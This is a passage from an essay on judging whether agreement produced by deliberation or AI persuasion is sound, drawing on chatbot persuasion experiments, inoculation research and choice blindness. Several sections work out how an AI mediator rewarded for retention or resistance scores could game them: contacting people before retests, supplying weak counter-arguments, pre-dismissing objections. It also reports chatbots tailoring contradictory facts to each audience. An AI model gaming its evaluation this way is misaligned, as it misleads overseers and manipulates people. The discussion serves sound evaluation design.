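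Suppose r12 and r23 are both 0.60 and r13 is 0.54. The reliability is then (0.60 × 0.60) / 0.54, or 0.67. Dividing r12 by the reliability gives a stability of 0.90 between the first two surveys. Most of the apparent change came from careless answering, and people's underlying views hardly changed.

The method works because carelessness lowers the correlation between two surveys by the same amount however long the gap between them, while real changes add up. If carelessness explained all the changes in answers, r13 would be 0.60, the same as the other correlations. If all the changes were real, r13 would be 0.60 × 0.60, or 0.36. The actual value is 0.54, much closer to 0.60. Converse relied on the same reasoning when he doubted that people whose answers changed had changed their minds.

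Heise's method makes assumptions that a deliberative poll can easily violate. It requires that questions be equally reliable in every survey, and that people's errors in one survey be unrelated to their errors in the next. It also requires that later changes don't systematically undo earlier ones, but in Dallas they did. Suppose that people answer with perfect care, change their views over the weekend and then go most of the way back, so that r12 and r23 are 0.60 and r13 is 0.90. The formula gives a reliability of 0.40 and a stability of 1.5, which is impossible and so at least warns the researcher that something is wrong. If people go only part of the way back, r13 might be 0.54, and the formula would give the same plausible result as before and count a real change of mind as carelessness.

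The control group offers a way round this. Its members answered the same questions at the same three times but did not attend the weekend, so their answers would not reflect a shift caused by the event and a later drift back. Researchers could use the control group to estimate the reliability of the questions and then apply that estimate to the participants. Fishkin and colleagues have put the data online. Researchers would still need to compare average answers, because if every participant moved exactly one point to the left, the correlation would be 1 despite the change.

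### Why opinions went back

If the fading in Dallas was real, the agreement might never have been very good. Thirteen people who spend four days together may start to like one another and want to agree, even on a confidential questionnaire. Some may have found an expert's argument convincing at the time but been unable to reconstruct it a month later.

Fishkin and colleagues put more weight on what people went home to, which was their usual friends and news and an unusually nasty campaign. The fading of warmer feelings towards the other party fits this explanation. So does a finding in *Deliberative Distortions*, a study of small-group discussions, that deliberation can undo some of the outside world's effects on people's attitudes. Those effects presumably return when people go home. On this account, the fading results from people's surroundings and is weak evidence about the quality of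 the arguments.

A return to old habits explains the participants' later shifts, on average, more simply than new facts do. They moved back to the right on immigration and foreign policy and back to the left on the economy, in each case towards where they had started, and new facts would have produced that pattern only by a considerable coincidence. A pandemic began between the weekend and the retest, and it probably led some people to reconsider health care or border policy, but the control group lived through the same events. Some individuals may still have had good reasons for changing their minds again.

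A better retest could separate some of these explanations. Before repeating the questions, researchers could remind half the participants of the main arguments on both sides. If those participants returned to their opinions from the weekend, they had probably forgotten the arguments or stopped hearing one side of them. If they didn't, researchers could ask what they had learned since the weekend.

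An organiser whose pay depended on the retention share would have no reason to go to this trouble. Sound revision lowers the share just as much as forgetting does, so the organiser could raise it by regularly reminding participants of what they had decided and not of what had happened since. That would be expensive with 523 people and a small staff, but an AI system could do it by private message at almost no cost. Persuasive chatbots can also change opinions in ways that outlast the conversation, so the system might be able to produce lasting changes without the weekend of deliberation.

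## Persuasive chatbots: engineered agreement at a later retest

A chatbot can lead two people to the same answer by persuading each of them separately. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) tested whether people's answers would stay closer together after such conversations. Walter ran the first of two experiments in December 2024.

As a group, the 811 American participants matched the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and political affiliation. They rated what the next administration should do about the war in Ukraine, on a scale from 1 (stop all support) to 7 (do whatever it takes to help Ukraine win). The middle option, 4, was to keep support at its current level. Walter excluded people who had already chosen 4, because the aim was to move participants to that position.

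Each participant could then chat for six minutes with GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI. In one group, the model had hidden instructions to persuade people to choose option 4, along with arguments for use on either side. In the other group, it had instructions to make people more confident in the view they already held. In both groups, the model had each person's starting answer. Everyone then described a favourite holiday, as a short distraction, before answering the question again.

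In the persuasion group, 32.8% of people moved closer to the middle, compared with 9.1% in the other group. Most people in both groups didn't move at all. On average, the persuasive chatbot reduced people's distance from the middle by 0.39 points relative to the other chatbot, as if two people in five had each moved one step. (Walter's headline figure is a fall in polarisation of about 20 percentage points, which is harder to interpret because distance on a seven-point scale isn't a percentage.)

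The gap between the average liberal and the average conservative fell from 1.86 points to 1.58. The two sides moved towards each other, liberals from 4.70 to 4.53 and conservatives from 2.84 to 2.95, whereas in Dallas, Democrats and Republicans had moved in the same direction on refugees. Walter calls the second chatbot neutral, although it was meant to tell people they were right. But the gap in that group grew by only 0.04 points, so most of the difference between the two chatbot groups came from the persuasion.

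About a month later, 70.1% of the participants answered the same question in what looked like an unrelated survey. Walter used a different account name, a new layout and filler questions so that people wouldn't connect the survey with the chatbot and try to give a consistent or pleasing answer. The persuasion group was still significantly closer to the middle. Walter plots the remaining effect but doesn't report what share of the original effect remained. The people who came back had initially responded to the chatbot about as strongly as the whole sample, which is reassuring but doesn't show whether the missing 30% changed back.

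### One answer, two sets of arguments

Walter had chosen the point of agreement before the conversations began, and the chatbot used different arguments to bring people to it depending on their initial views. For people who wanted to cut support, one argument that Walter had fact-checked began "We don't pay all that much" and put American aid at about 0.35% of a year's national output. For people who wanted to increase support, the corresponding argument, also fact-checked by Walter, began "We pay a lot" and gave a total of $175 billion.

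The arguments about spending at home are harder to reconcile. The chatbot could tell people who wanted to cut aid that American infrastructure and schools were short of money because of a lack of political will, not the cost of aid to Ukraine, while telling people who wanted more aid that the money might have gone to infrastructure and schools.

Rawls's citizens also support the same principles for different reasons, but each of them can hear the others' reasons and still support the principles. Here, someone who accepted option 4 because the aid was cheap might go back to option 3 after hearing the argument that persuaded a neighbour. A retest a month later wouldn't reveal this unless the two had talked by then.

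The choice of the middle as the point of agreement also needs justification. In an earlier draft, Walter called it debatable and defended it by arguing that people tend to prefer the status quo and that option 4 would have been the most popular answer if he hadn't excluded the people who chose it. The draft contrasts this with conspiracy theories, where evidence can show which position is right. "The current level" also changes over time, so a person who chose option 4 in two successive years could be endorsing very different amounts of aid, and the retest would still count the view as durable.

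Walter's second experiment, on whether the US should admit fewer immigrants, compared the chatbot with a list of arguments to read and with human persuaders, who came from the other side of the debate and would earn a $1 bonus for persuading the participant. Average distance from the middle fell by 0.14 points with the chatbot, 0.10 with the human persuaders and 0.24 with the text. The differences between these figures could be due to chance. Part of each fall could also be due to chance, because people who start at the ends of a scale can only move inwards, and the experiment had no control group without persuasion.

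The text did at least as well as the chatbot, and it contained all ten arguments, five for each side, whereas a typical chatbot conversation used four of them. People who have already read the other side's arguments may be less likely to change their minds when they see those arguments again. A retest of both groups could have checked this, but Walter retested only the participants in the Ukraine experiment.

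### After one month and after ten

For retention shares we need larger experiments in which the chatbot argued for one side. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), nearly 77,000 British adults each discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. A month later, the researchers again questioned some of the people who had talked to GPT-4o.

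Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, retested people after a longer delay. They compared newer AI systems with human persuaders, who included ordinary crowd workers, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters, four of them world champions. The text conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. In September 2026, 5 to 10 months later, 2,782 of the people targeted for persuasion rated the same policies again.

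People who talked to an AI system had moved 12.9 points further towards its side on a 100-point scale straight after the conversation than people who had chatted about something non-political. At the retest, the difference was 1.9 points. For people who talked to a human persuader, the difference was 7.3 points straight after the conversation and 0.4 points at the retest.

| Persuader | Issues | Time until retest | Retention share |
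|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Ten UK policies | One month | 36% |
| GPT-4o | A much wider set of UK policies | One month | 42% |
| Several newer AI systems | Ten UK policies | 5 to 10 months | 15% |
| Human persuaders | The same ten policies | 5 to 10 months | 5% |

The last two shares are calculated from rounded effects; the 2026 paper gives 14% for AI, presumably from unrounded figures. The large difference between the shares is uncertain because the margins of error are wide. The AI effect at the retest could plausibly be anything from 0.4 to 3.3 points, or 3% to 26% of the original. The human effect could be anything from slightly below zero to 1.9 points, or 26% of the original. The conclusion that AI persuasion left a larger effect, by about 1.5 points, is therefore safer than the conclusion that it faded more slowly. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that they preregistered the main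 experiments but not the follow-up.

A study the size of the one in Dallas could easily have missed an effect as small as 1.9 points, so we can't conclude that a 14-minute chat had a more lasting effect than the weekend there.

The immediate effects matter too, because agreement may be needed for only one evening. Among people who initially opposed the policy being defended, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human persuader, depending on the kind of persuader. In a group of 100 split evenly between supporters and opponents, the AI system would raise support from 50 to about 74 in one session, provided that no supporters became opponents. That is close to the 80 that Alder and Birch reached in an evening. The average effect at the retest doesn't show how many of the people who switched still supported the policy, because someone who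 had moved from 45 to 55 on the scale would become an opponent again after only a small drop.

In the table, about 40% of the effect remains after one month and 15% after ten. If an effect lost 60% of its size every month, 16% would remain after two months and almost nothing after ten. Either fading slows down a great deal, or the studies differ in ways other than the delay. The studies do differ in other ways. The 2026 experiments used newer models and told all of them to argue with facts, while the 2025 experiments rotated through eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to moral values. The debaters had also picked the 2026 issues as the ones they expected to argue best, and many people in the 2026 study had several conversations.

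To track how attitude change fades, researchers must question the same people several times after the same conversation. *Durable attitude change using active processing*, a University of Waterloo thesis, did this with GPT-3.5, an older model, which argued about free trade and whether people should be allowed to sell their kidneys. Every type of argument changed attitudes at first, and most of the changes lasted at least a week. By the seventh week, only the arguments in story form still had an effect, although attitudes overall remained different after 18 weeks. However, each retest may remind people of the conversation and so slow the fading that the study measures.

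### Whether lasting agreement is sound

An agreement is sound, in the sense used here, if people accept it because of accurate information and relevant reasons. People still held the agreement produced by Walter's chatbot a month later, but this is evidence of soundness only to the extent that sound agreements last more often than unsound ones. For example, if half of all agreements were sound, and 60% of the sound ones lasted a month compared with 50% of the others, learning that an agreement lasted would raise the chance that it is sound from 50% to about 55%. That increase would hardly justify the cost of the survey.

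Psychologists have a reason to expect a bigger difference, because attitudes formed by thinking carefully about arguments tend to last longer than those based on cues, such as how confident or well informed a speaker seems. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore thought that AI persuasion might fade faster than human persuasion. In their experiments, the AI systems produced replies of nearly 300 words almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54 words, so people talking to the AI may have had less chance to think of objections. But the AI effect kept at least as large a share of its original size as the human effect did. Given the margins of error, this is weak evidence against the psychologists' expectation, and nobody directly measured how carefully people thought.

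The Waterloo thesis addresses the question more directly. People who vividly remembered talking to the chatbot had changed their attitudes more, but remembering its argument accurately made no difference. Their new attitudes may still be sound. Most people who believe that smoking causes cancer couldn't describe a single study, and they are right to keep believing it. But the result suggests that an attitude can last for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the argument. If so, a retest can't be used to judge whether the argument was good.

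Walter's follow-up is another example. If "we don't pay all that much" and "we pay a lot" can both help bring people to the same answer and help them keep that answer for a month, then durability can't show whether they reached it by weighing the whole case.

### Accurate information can last too

Durability would still be useful if people held on to accurate information for longer than misleading information. The best evidence for this comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), in which people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with a chatbot that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the fall was no smaller two months later. That is a retention share of around 100%, well above anything in the table. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*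 (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) extends this work to theories about events that are still developing.

Accuracy could explain the difference, because someone who learns why the evidence doesn't fit a theory still has that reason to reject it two months later. But the subject matter could also explain it. Views about immigration or taxation depend partly on values, and the news gives people reasons to reconsider them every week, while few people hear new arguments about the moon landings that often.

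To separate the effect of accuracy from other influences, researchers would have to persuade people of something false and see how long the belief lasted. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, did the first part. They asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a chatbot argue for or against it. In the first of four experiments, the chatbot was a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Belief fell by 12.1 points out of 100 when it argued against the theory and rose by 13.6 when it argued in favour, and the two effects did not differ significantly in size. An ordinary version of GPT-4o produced similar results. The one sign of an advantage for the truth was that changes of 40 points or more were over twice as common among people who heard the case against the theory (16%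 compared with 7%).

The researchers couldn't ethically test how long the false persuasion lasted. They debriefed the people they had misled and had a chatbot correct the false claims straight away, which brought belief below its starting level. We therefore know how long the effect of the true arguments lasted, but have no comparable figure for the false ones. Until someone finds an ethical way to get one, the conspiracy studies can show that accurate information lasts, but not that it lasts longer than false information.

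The immediate effects suggest that people don't screen claims for accuracy as they listen. Across 13 groups of conversations in the 2026 comparison of AI and human persuaders, the number of factual claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. How strongly people suspected their partner of making things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate.

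In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When they told a newer version of GPT-4o to argue with facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The inaccuracy may be a by-product of making so many claims. They found some support for this when they told another model to invent information and it didn't become more persuasive. However, this was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

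Restricting a chatbot to accurate claims makes it less persuasive only when it argues for something false. Costello and colleagues told ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate claims. Its arguments against conspiracy theories worked about as well as without that instruction, while its arguments for them raised belief by only 4.6 points, down from 11.9. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model ended up arguing against the theory it was supposed to promote. But the model could still mislead with accurate facts by picking suggestive details and leaving out the context.

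Walter's chatbot similarly used two fact-checked figures for the cost of aid, each intended only for the people whom that figure would move in the desired direction. A fact-check of the conversation would not have revealed this selection, and the retest did not reveal it either. To find it, someone would have had to ask what each participant had not heard.

### Making agreement last cheaply

If an AI mediator were rewarded for its retention share, the honest way to earn the reward would be to help people reach views they will still find convincing after further thought. Talking to them again before the retest would take less effort, though Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain or add to a persuasive effect.

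Suppose that each conversation moves people by 10 points and that 40% of any effect remains a month later. After a single conversation, a retest at one month finds 4 points. If the system holds the same conversation every month, the leftovers build up until people are about 16.7 points from where they started just after each conversation and 6.7 points just before the next. A researcher who knew only about the first conversation would divide 6.7 by 10 and report a retention share of 67%. The effect of a conversation hasn't become any more durable, and the agreement is no better than it was. (In practice, later conversations would probably move people less than the first, as they ran out of new things to hear.)

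If the Waterloo finding about memory is causal, a friendly reminder of the conversation, sent just before the retest, could be enough to maintain the new attitude, even if it repeats none of the arguments.

Commitment gives people a reason to stand by an answer regardless of its merits, because going back on a public promise is awkward. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, tested whether chatbots could get people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Telling the chatbot to build up people's commitment raised the share who signed by 20.6 percentage points, and telling it to help them plan when and how they would act raised the share by 21.2 points. Telling it to provide information about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but raised signing the least,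 by 16.2 points.

Across versions of the chatbot, the effect on attitudes did not predict the effect on signing. A chatbot could therefore collect many signatures without changing many minds. The signatures came mainly from people who were already sympathetic, so commitment may be better at keeping existing supporters than at keeping converts. Signers also had to give an email address and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition, which also supplied the reminders.

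It is uncertain whether any of this would raise a retention share, because the petition experiments measured people's attitudes only straight after the conversation. The comparison with professional canvassers provides some evidence against it. An AI system persuaded people to give an average of 21.3 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, but when the same people received another £1 about four and a half months later, there was no detectable effect on their giving. Stating reasons for a view may commit people more strongly than making a small donation does, and experiments on choice blindness suggest that this can happen even with a view they never held.

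Walter's disguised survey guards against participants who want to please the researcher, but not against a system that keeps contacting them between the conversation and the retest. An evaluator could ask for a log of every message, but would have to rely on the system's owner to supply it. It would be better to bar the system from contacting a randomly chosen half of the participants until after the retest. If only that half's agreement faded, the continued contact would explain why the other half's lasted.

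## Competing arguments: whether an agreement survives the other side's case

An agreement can last until a retest because nobody has challenged it in the meantime, as may have happened with Walter's compromise on Ukraine. Counter-persuasion challenges the agreement by presenting the other side's arguments.

Some people will change their answer whatever they hear. The marker is therefore the shift after a counter-message, compared with a control group that gets none:

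shift = (fall among people who hear the counter-message) − (fall among similar people who don't)

Birch's majority for closing the high street shrank from 80 to 45 after the shopkeepers spoke. If another 80 similar supporters heard a talk on the history of the town hall instead, and 5 of them changed their answer, the shopkeepers' arguments would account for 30 of the 35 lost supporters. The correction matters because everyone in the test has just said yes, so careless answers and passing enthusiasm can only make the total fall.

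### Whoever speaks last

The timing of an opposing message matters as well as its content. *Dynamic Public Opinion* (Dennis Chong and James Druckman, 2010) reports two experiments in which people received opposing messages either together or days or weeks apart. One concerned the Patriot Act, which expanded the American government's surveillance powers after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the other concerned a proposal to manage urban growth. Messages that arrived together cancelled each other out. When time passed between them, most people ended up closer to the later message, because the effect of the earlier one had faded.

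Suppose support for a policy stands at 50 on a 100-point scale, a message in favour adds 10 points and a message against takes away 10. Heard together, they leave support at 50. If the message in favour comes first and its effect has faded to 3 points by the time people hear the message against, support ends at 43. In the opposite order, with the same fading, it ends at 57, so order alone makes a difference of 14 points.

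Anyone who tests an agreement against opposing arguments has to report how long after the original message those arguments came, because the original arguments still have their full effect the same evening but have lost some of it a month later.

Chong and Druckman also found that some people held on to their first view. These people weighed each message as it came in and formed an opinion from it, either by habit or because the researchers had asked them to. The researchers decided which message came first, so many of the people who stood by one side would presumably have stood by the other if they had heard it first, even though they sound like ideal participants.

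### Beliefs raised in a germ-free environment

The psychologist William McGuire thought that people protect their beliefs mainly by avoiding arguments against them. A belief that nobody attacks is then like an animal raised without germs, healthy but defenceless. McGuire proposed to inoculate people by showing them a weakened counter-argument and its refutation, which should alert them that their belief can be attacked and help them resist a stronger attack later.

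He tested this on truisms, beliefs so widely shared that most people have never heard anyone dispute them. In one experiment, McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, had 168 Illinois students read short essays on four health beliefs, such as that everyone should brush their teeth after every meal. The students thought they were trying out a test of analytical ability. A supportive essay gave two arguments for the belief, a refutational essay mentioned two arguments against it and rebutted them, and an attack developed two arguments against it in earnest. Some attacks used the arguments that the students had already seen refuted, and others used new ones. These were the average beliefs on a 15-point scale when the defence came before the attack:

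| Defence | No attack | Attack with refuted arguments | Attack with new arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.44 | | 9.94 |
| Supportive | 13.48 | | 10.54 |
| Refutational | 11.30 | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Both | 12.62 | 11.51 | 11.25 |

The supportive essay produced the strongest belief before any attack, so a mediator that chose its material by immediate endorsement would pick it. But an attack reduced that belief by 2.9 points, slightly more than the 2.5-point drop among students with no defence.

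Refutation almost completely protected the belief against the arguments it addressed. It gave no protection against new ones, although McGuire cites other experiments in which it gave some. Combining refutation with the supportive essay worked better against new arguments, perhaps because the refutation gave students a reason to take the supporting arguments seriously.

The result depends on the control group. Students who read only a refutation had an average belief of 11.30, so by the marker's definition, new arguments shifted them by 1.3 points, about half as much as undefended students. Judged by the final level of belief, however, the refutation had no benefit. The 11.30 is suspicious because it would mean that an attack raised belief to 12.16. Some of the averages come from as few as 24 answers, so this may be due to chance.

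*Sixty Years Later* (Fransen, Mollen and colleagues, 2023) repeated McGuire's first inoculation experiment, which he had run with Demetrios Papageorgis, on a larger sample of 679 students at three Dutch universities. The topics were the benefits of antibiotics and of investment in education, and the attack came two to seven days after the preparatory reading. On the same 15-point scale, average belief fell by 1.40 points among inoculated students, 2.22 among those who had read nothing beforehand and 2.40 among those who had read supporting arguments.

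Inoculation thus removed over a third of the fall, an effect of about 0.4 standard deviations, which is in line with an earlier meta-analysis of inoculation studies. It worked better on education, where the fall was 1.74 points with inoculation and 3.04 without. On antibiotics, the falls were 1.06 and 1.40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fransen and colleagues used McGuire's original 1961 texts for that topic, and their arguments may no longer be persuasive.

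Every student in the replication faced the attack, so its data can be used to compare the treatments but not to calculate the shift defined above. The researchers invited back only students who scored at least 10, some of whom would probably have scored lower the second time even without the attack. Because this selection came after the first essays, it may also have excluded some students whom the inoculation had unsettled.

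The researchers had trouble finding truisms to attack. In a pilot test with 56 students, none of McGuire's original truisms reached the required average of 13. A group that has just argued about its high street is even further from the germ-free state. A weak version of an objection may do little for people who have already heard the full one.

Chatbots can also deliver the counter-message. Costello and colleagues used one to correct the false claims in their conspiracy experiments, but they also told people they had been misled, a warning nobody can give in an honest dispute. A fairer test would have one system argue for a policy and another argue against it, with equal time and without telling people which to trust.

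### Dogmatists resist too

Someone who ignores all counter-arguments, or never hears them, gets a perfect score for resistance. Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012), in *A Source of Bias in Public Opinion Stability*, point out that most experiments on political messages make participants read whatever the researcher gives them. In their own experiment, on health care policy, some participants could choose what to read. These participants kept the opinion they had formed from the first message and rejected later messages, much as people did when the researchers repeated the first message several times. Their opinions seem to have been stable because they chose their reading in a biased way.

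Researchers can separate reasonable firmness from dogmatism by varying the quality of the counter-argument, since good reasons should move people more than bad ones. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed this method to study when people think about what they hear. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman used it on 145 students at the University of Missouri in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (1981).

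The students heard a recording that argued for a compulsory exam in their main subject before graduation, which few of them wanted. Every version contained eight arguments and was about the same length. The strong version relied on data, such as a claim that the exams had reversed falling test scores at other universities. The weak version relied on opinions and anecdotes, including one about a friend of the author who took such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job. The researchers also varied when the exam would start (next year or in ten years) and who had supposedly produced the report (a high-school class or a commission led by a Princeton professor).

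Students were swayed more by the quality of the arguments, and less by the source's expertise, when the exam would affect them. In that case, those who heard strong arguments were about 1.1 standard deviations more favourable than those who heard weak ones, compared with about 0.3 when the exam would start in ten years. The gap between more and less expert sources was only 0.1 when the exam was close and 0.7 when it was remote.

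The same design gives a score for an agreement:

score = shift after strong counter-arguments − shift after weak ones

If both groups use the same control group, its change cancels out of the subtraction. Researchers still need the control group to find out how large each shift was. Consider three invented groups of 100 people who have accepted the same proposal:

| Group | Shift after strong arguments | Shift after weak arguments | Score |
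|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 15 | 2 | 13 |
| C | 15 | 14 | 1 |

A is the most resistant to counterarguments, but it responds almost equally to strong and weak ones. So does C, which gives way to both. B responds better to reasons, since it moves much more than A under a strong argument and hardly moves under a weak one. A and C have the same score for opposite reasons, so researchers should report the shifts under both arguments along with the score.

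B's high score doesn't mean that its agreement is right, or even that it will last. If the strong arguments are sound, perhaps all 100 people should have changed their minds. The score measures how people respond to reasons. Agreement in a high-scoring group is worth more mainly because it would probably lose support if it had a serious flaw.

### What makes an argument strong

This requires arguments already sorted into strong and weak. Petty and colleagues used a pretest, classing arguments as strong if they mostly prompted favourable thoughts and weak if they mostly prompted objections. By this standard, a strong argument is one that similar people find persuasive when they think about it. If those people share a blind spot, a group with the same blind spot will score higher because of it.

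It is also unclear how the two versions differed. *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo’s ‘Strong’ And ‘Weak’ Arguments* (2002), a conference paper, describes an experiment by Areni and Lutz that separated how likely a claimed consequence is from how desirable it is. Participants saw a difference between Petty and Cacioppo's strong and weak arguments only in desirability. For example, reversing a decline in test scores is more desirable than helping one friend's career, whether or not the exams would reverse the decline.

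In the high street example, a warning of ruined shops could therefore count as strong because ruin is frightening, even without evidence, while a well-documented two-minute bus delay would count as weak. A group that responded sensibly to the evidence could then get a low score. A better test would hold the consequence fixed and vary the evidence for it, for example by comparing a forecast based on sales in ten similar towns with one based on a shopkeeper's hunch.

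People's prior knowledge also makes the score harder to interpret. *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, a dissertation with two experiments, found that personal stakes increased the advantage of strong arguments over weak ones, but in the first experiment only among people who said they knew little about the subject. The second experiment, which manipulated knowledge, gave the same result. Well-informed people may be more biased when something is at stake. They may also have heard the strong arguments before, in which case those arguments have already had their effect.

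That second possibility makes a deliberation harder to score. If Alder spent the evening on the shopkeepers' best points and allowed for them in its decision, repeating those points will hardly move it, and it will score much like the dogmatic group A. A strong argument that Alder hasn't heard would be a fairer test, though a thorough discussion leaves fewer of these to find.

### The same problem in machines

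Language models often abandon a correct answer when simply asked whether they are sure. They need to resist this pressure while still accepting corrections when they are wrong. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) tried to teach models both skills in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*.

They had two small models discuss trivia questions. At each turn, a model wrote several alternative replies, some of them stubborn or receptive and others built on logic, emotion or a claim to authority, so that each question produced a branching tree of possible conversations. A reply earned a point if its answer was correct, plus all the points of the replies that grew out of it:

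score of a reply = own point + sum of the scores of the replies that follow

A bare "I disagree" earns no point of its own, but scores 2 if it leads to two correct replies. The researchers then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring of two alternatives. One version learned only from examples of rightly resisting, another only from examples of rightly accepting, and a third from an equal mixture. These are the results for Llama-3.1-70B, a model released by Meta in 2024:

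| Training | Adopts misinformation | Keeps a right answer against a wrong one | Gives up a wrong answer for a right one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Accepting only | 85.8% | 41.7% | 66.2% |
| Resisting only | 15.1% | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Balanced | 22.7% | 80.4% | 68.7% |

The model trained to resist scores highest on the misinformation test, which measures resistance alone, but it accepts only about one in seven valid corrections. In some training runs it stopped answering questions altogether, which made it hard to mislead but useless. This also explains why it did poorly even at keeping right answers.

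A version of the strong-minus-weak score ranks the models better. If we count every failure to keep a right answer as a shift, the untrained model shifts in 45.5% of the cases where it shouldn't and 61.5% of the cases where it should. That gives it a score of 16, compared with 49 for the balanced model.

Balanced training also made speaking order matter less. When the untrained 70B model discussed trivia with a weaker one, their accuracy was 8.7 points lower if the stronger model answered first, because it was then also the first to be influenced by the other. Balanced training removed most of this gap.

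Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could predict with about 96% accuracy whether a smaller balanced model would switch answers, using the probabilities it assigned to its original answer and to the alternative. How confident the other speaker sounded made no significant difference. Relying on these probabilities is a reasonable way to treat a bluffer, but the model may reject a correct answer that it finds implausible, just as a person may reject a good argument for an unfamiliar idea.

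The researchers could label persuasion as good or bad because trivia questions have answer keys. For questions about the high street, which have no answer key, the closest substitute is a panel that judges the arguments in advance, but this brings back the doubts about what makes an argument strong.

### An easier opponent

A small shift means little unless we know how skilled the persuader was. Alder lost 8 supporters to shopkeepers' arguments, but might have lost 30 to a debating champion or to one of the AI systems that won over nearly half of their opponents in a single conversation. To compare results from different groups, evaluators could use a fixed set of counter-messages or one named version of a model. But as persuaders improve, passing that fixed test will be weaker evidence that an agreement would survive outside it.

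If an AI mediator both produces the agreement and supplies the counter-arguments, it can raise the resistance score by supplying weak ones. Having someone else supply them would prevent this, but the mediator could still raise the score with little effort through inoculation. Before the test, it could show each supporter a page that mentions the expected objections and dismisses them.

Such a page can be honest. If it states an objection fairly and answers it accurately, it does part of what a good discussion does. But in both experiments, the material that made people harder to persuade was invented or unchecked. McGuire told his students afterwards that he had written the essays as propaganda, without necessarily following the evidence, and Fransen and colleagues gave their students a similar explanation.

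McGuire found that refutation protected beliefs far better against the arguments it covered than against new ones. An evaluator could therefore keep the counter-arguments secret and include some that the mediator is unlikely to have anticipated. Finding such arguments would be difficult on a familiar question, such as whether to close a street, because a capable system could list and rebut nearly every objection in advance.

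The strong-minus-weak score is less vulnerable to inoculation. Rebutting the strong arguments in advance reduces the shift they cause, so a group like B would look more like A and its score would fall. The mediator could get a better score by leaving the strong arguments unrebutted and teaching people to dismiss the weak ones. If weak arguments usually come as anecdotes and strong ones as statistics, as they did in Missouri, the mediator could do this by telling people to trust any argument that cites statistics. To detect this, the evaluator would have to include some weak arguments with many statistics and some strong ones with none.

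## Choice blindness: reasons given for views people never held

An evaluator can ask supporters why they accept the agreement instead of arguing with them. In the high street example, far more supporters in Alder than in Birch could give a reason of their own. This may not count in Alder's favour, because people can also give good reasons for a view they never held. Researchers at Lund University have demonstrated this by secretly changing people's answers and asking them to explain the changed answers. Many people don't notice the change, a failure known as choice blindness. Their explanations are confabulated, since their reasons can't have caused an answer they never gave.

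The earliest experiments, in 2005, used pairs of faces. People chose the face they found more attractive, and some then explained why they preferred the one they had turned down.

### The clipboard

A taste in faces may be a whim, so Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried the method on moral opinions. They approached 160 people in a park and gave each of them 12 statements on a clipboard. Some people got general principles, and others got issues from the Swedish news, such as whether governments should monitor email to fight crime and terrorism. The experiment went as follows:

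1. The person rates each statement from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). On the first page, a lightly glued slip of paper covers reversed versions of some statements.
2. The person folds the first page behind the clipboard to reach the second, and a patch of stronger glue on the back pulls the slip off.
3. The experimenter asks the person to turn back, read three statements aloud and explain the ratings. Two of the statements now mean the opposite of what the person rated, but the ratings are the same.
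4. The experimenter sums up each answer ("so you do agree that ...") to avoid misunderstandings.
5. Afterwards, the experimenter gradually reveals the trick and asks whether anything had seemed wrong.

Someone who had given an 8 to forbidding surveillance now appeared to have given an 8 to permitting it.

People corrected about 47% of the reversals, including a few that they mentioned only at the end, and 69% of people missed at least one of their two. They didn't miss them out of indifference, since the average unnoticed reversal moved the person's answer by 4.4 points on the nine-point scale. People were more likely to notice a reversal when their original rating was extreme, but they still missed nearly a third of the reversals of a 1 or a 9. People who described their moral opinions as strong were no better at noticing than anyone else.

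To find out which position people had argued for, Hall and colleagues removed any mention of the rating from the transcripts and had three raters guess the rating. The guesses matched the false ratings at least as well as the real ones (correlations of 0.71 and 0.59). In at least one explanation, 53% of participants argued for the opposite of their original view clearly enough that all three raters agreed.

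Converse might have said that these people had no opinion to begin with, but Hall and colleagues were reluctant to conclude that half the Swedish population had no view on the most prominent moral issues of the day. They also hesitated to blame the rating scale, because participants defended the new ratings. A later experiment by the same laboratory is a better reason to doubt that the answers were random.

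### A week later

Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, tested whether the false views last. They recruited people on the university campus, 140 for the first experiment and 232 for a repeat. Participants marked their agreement with 12 policy statements on a tablet, using a line from 0 to 100, and then went over four of their answers with the experimenter. The software had moved two of the four to the other side of the midline. A random half only read out their positions, and the other half also explained them. Anyone could change an answer. Everyone rated the same statements again on paper a few minutes later and about a week later.

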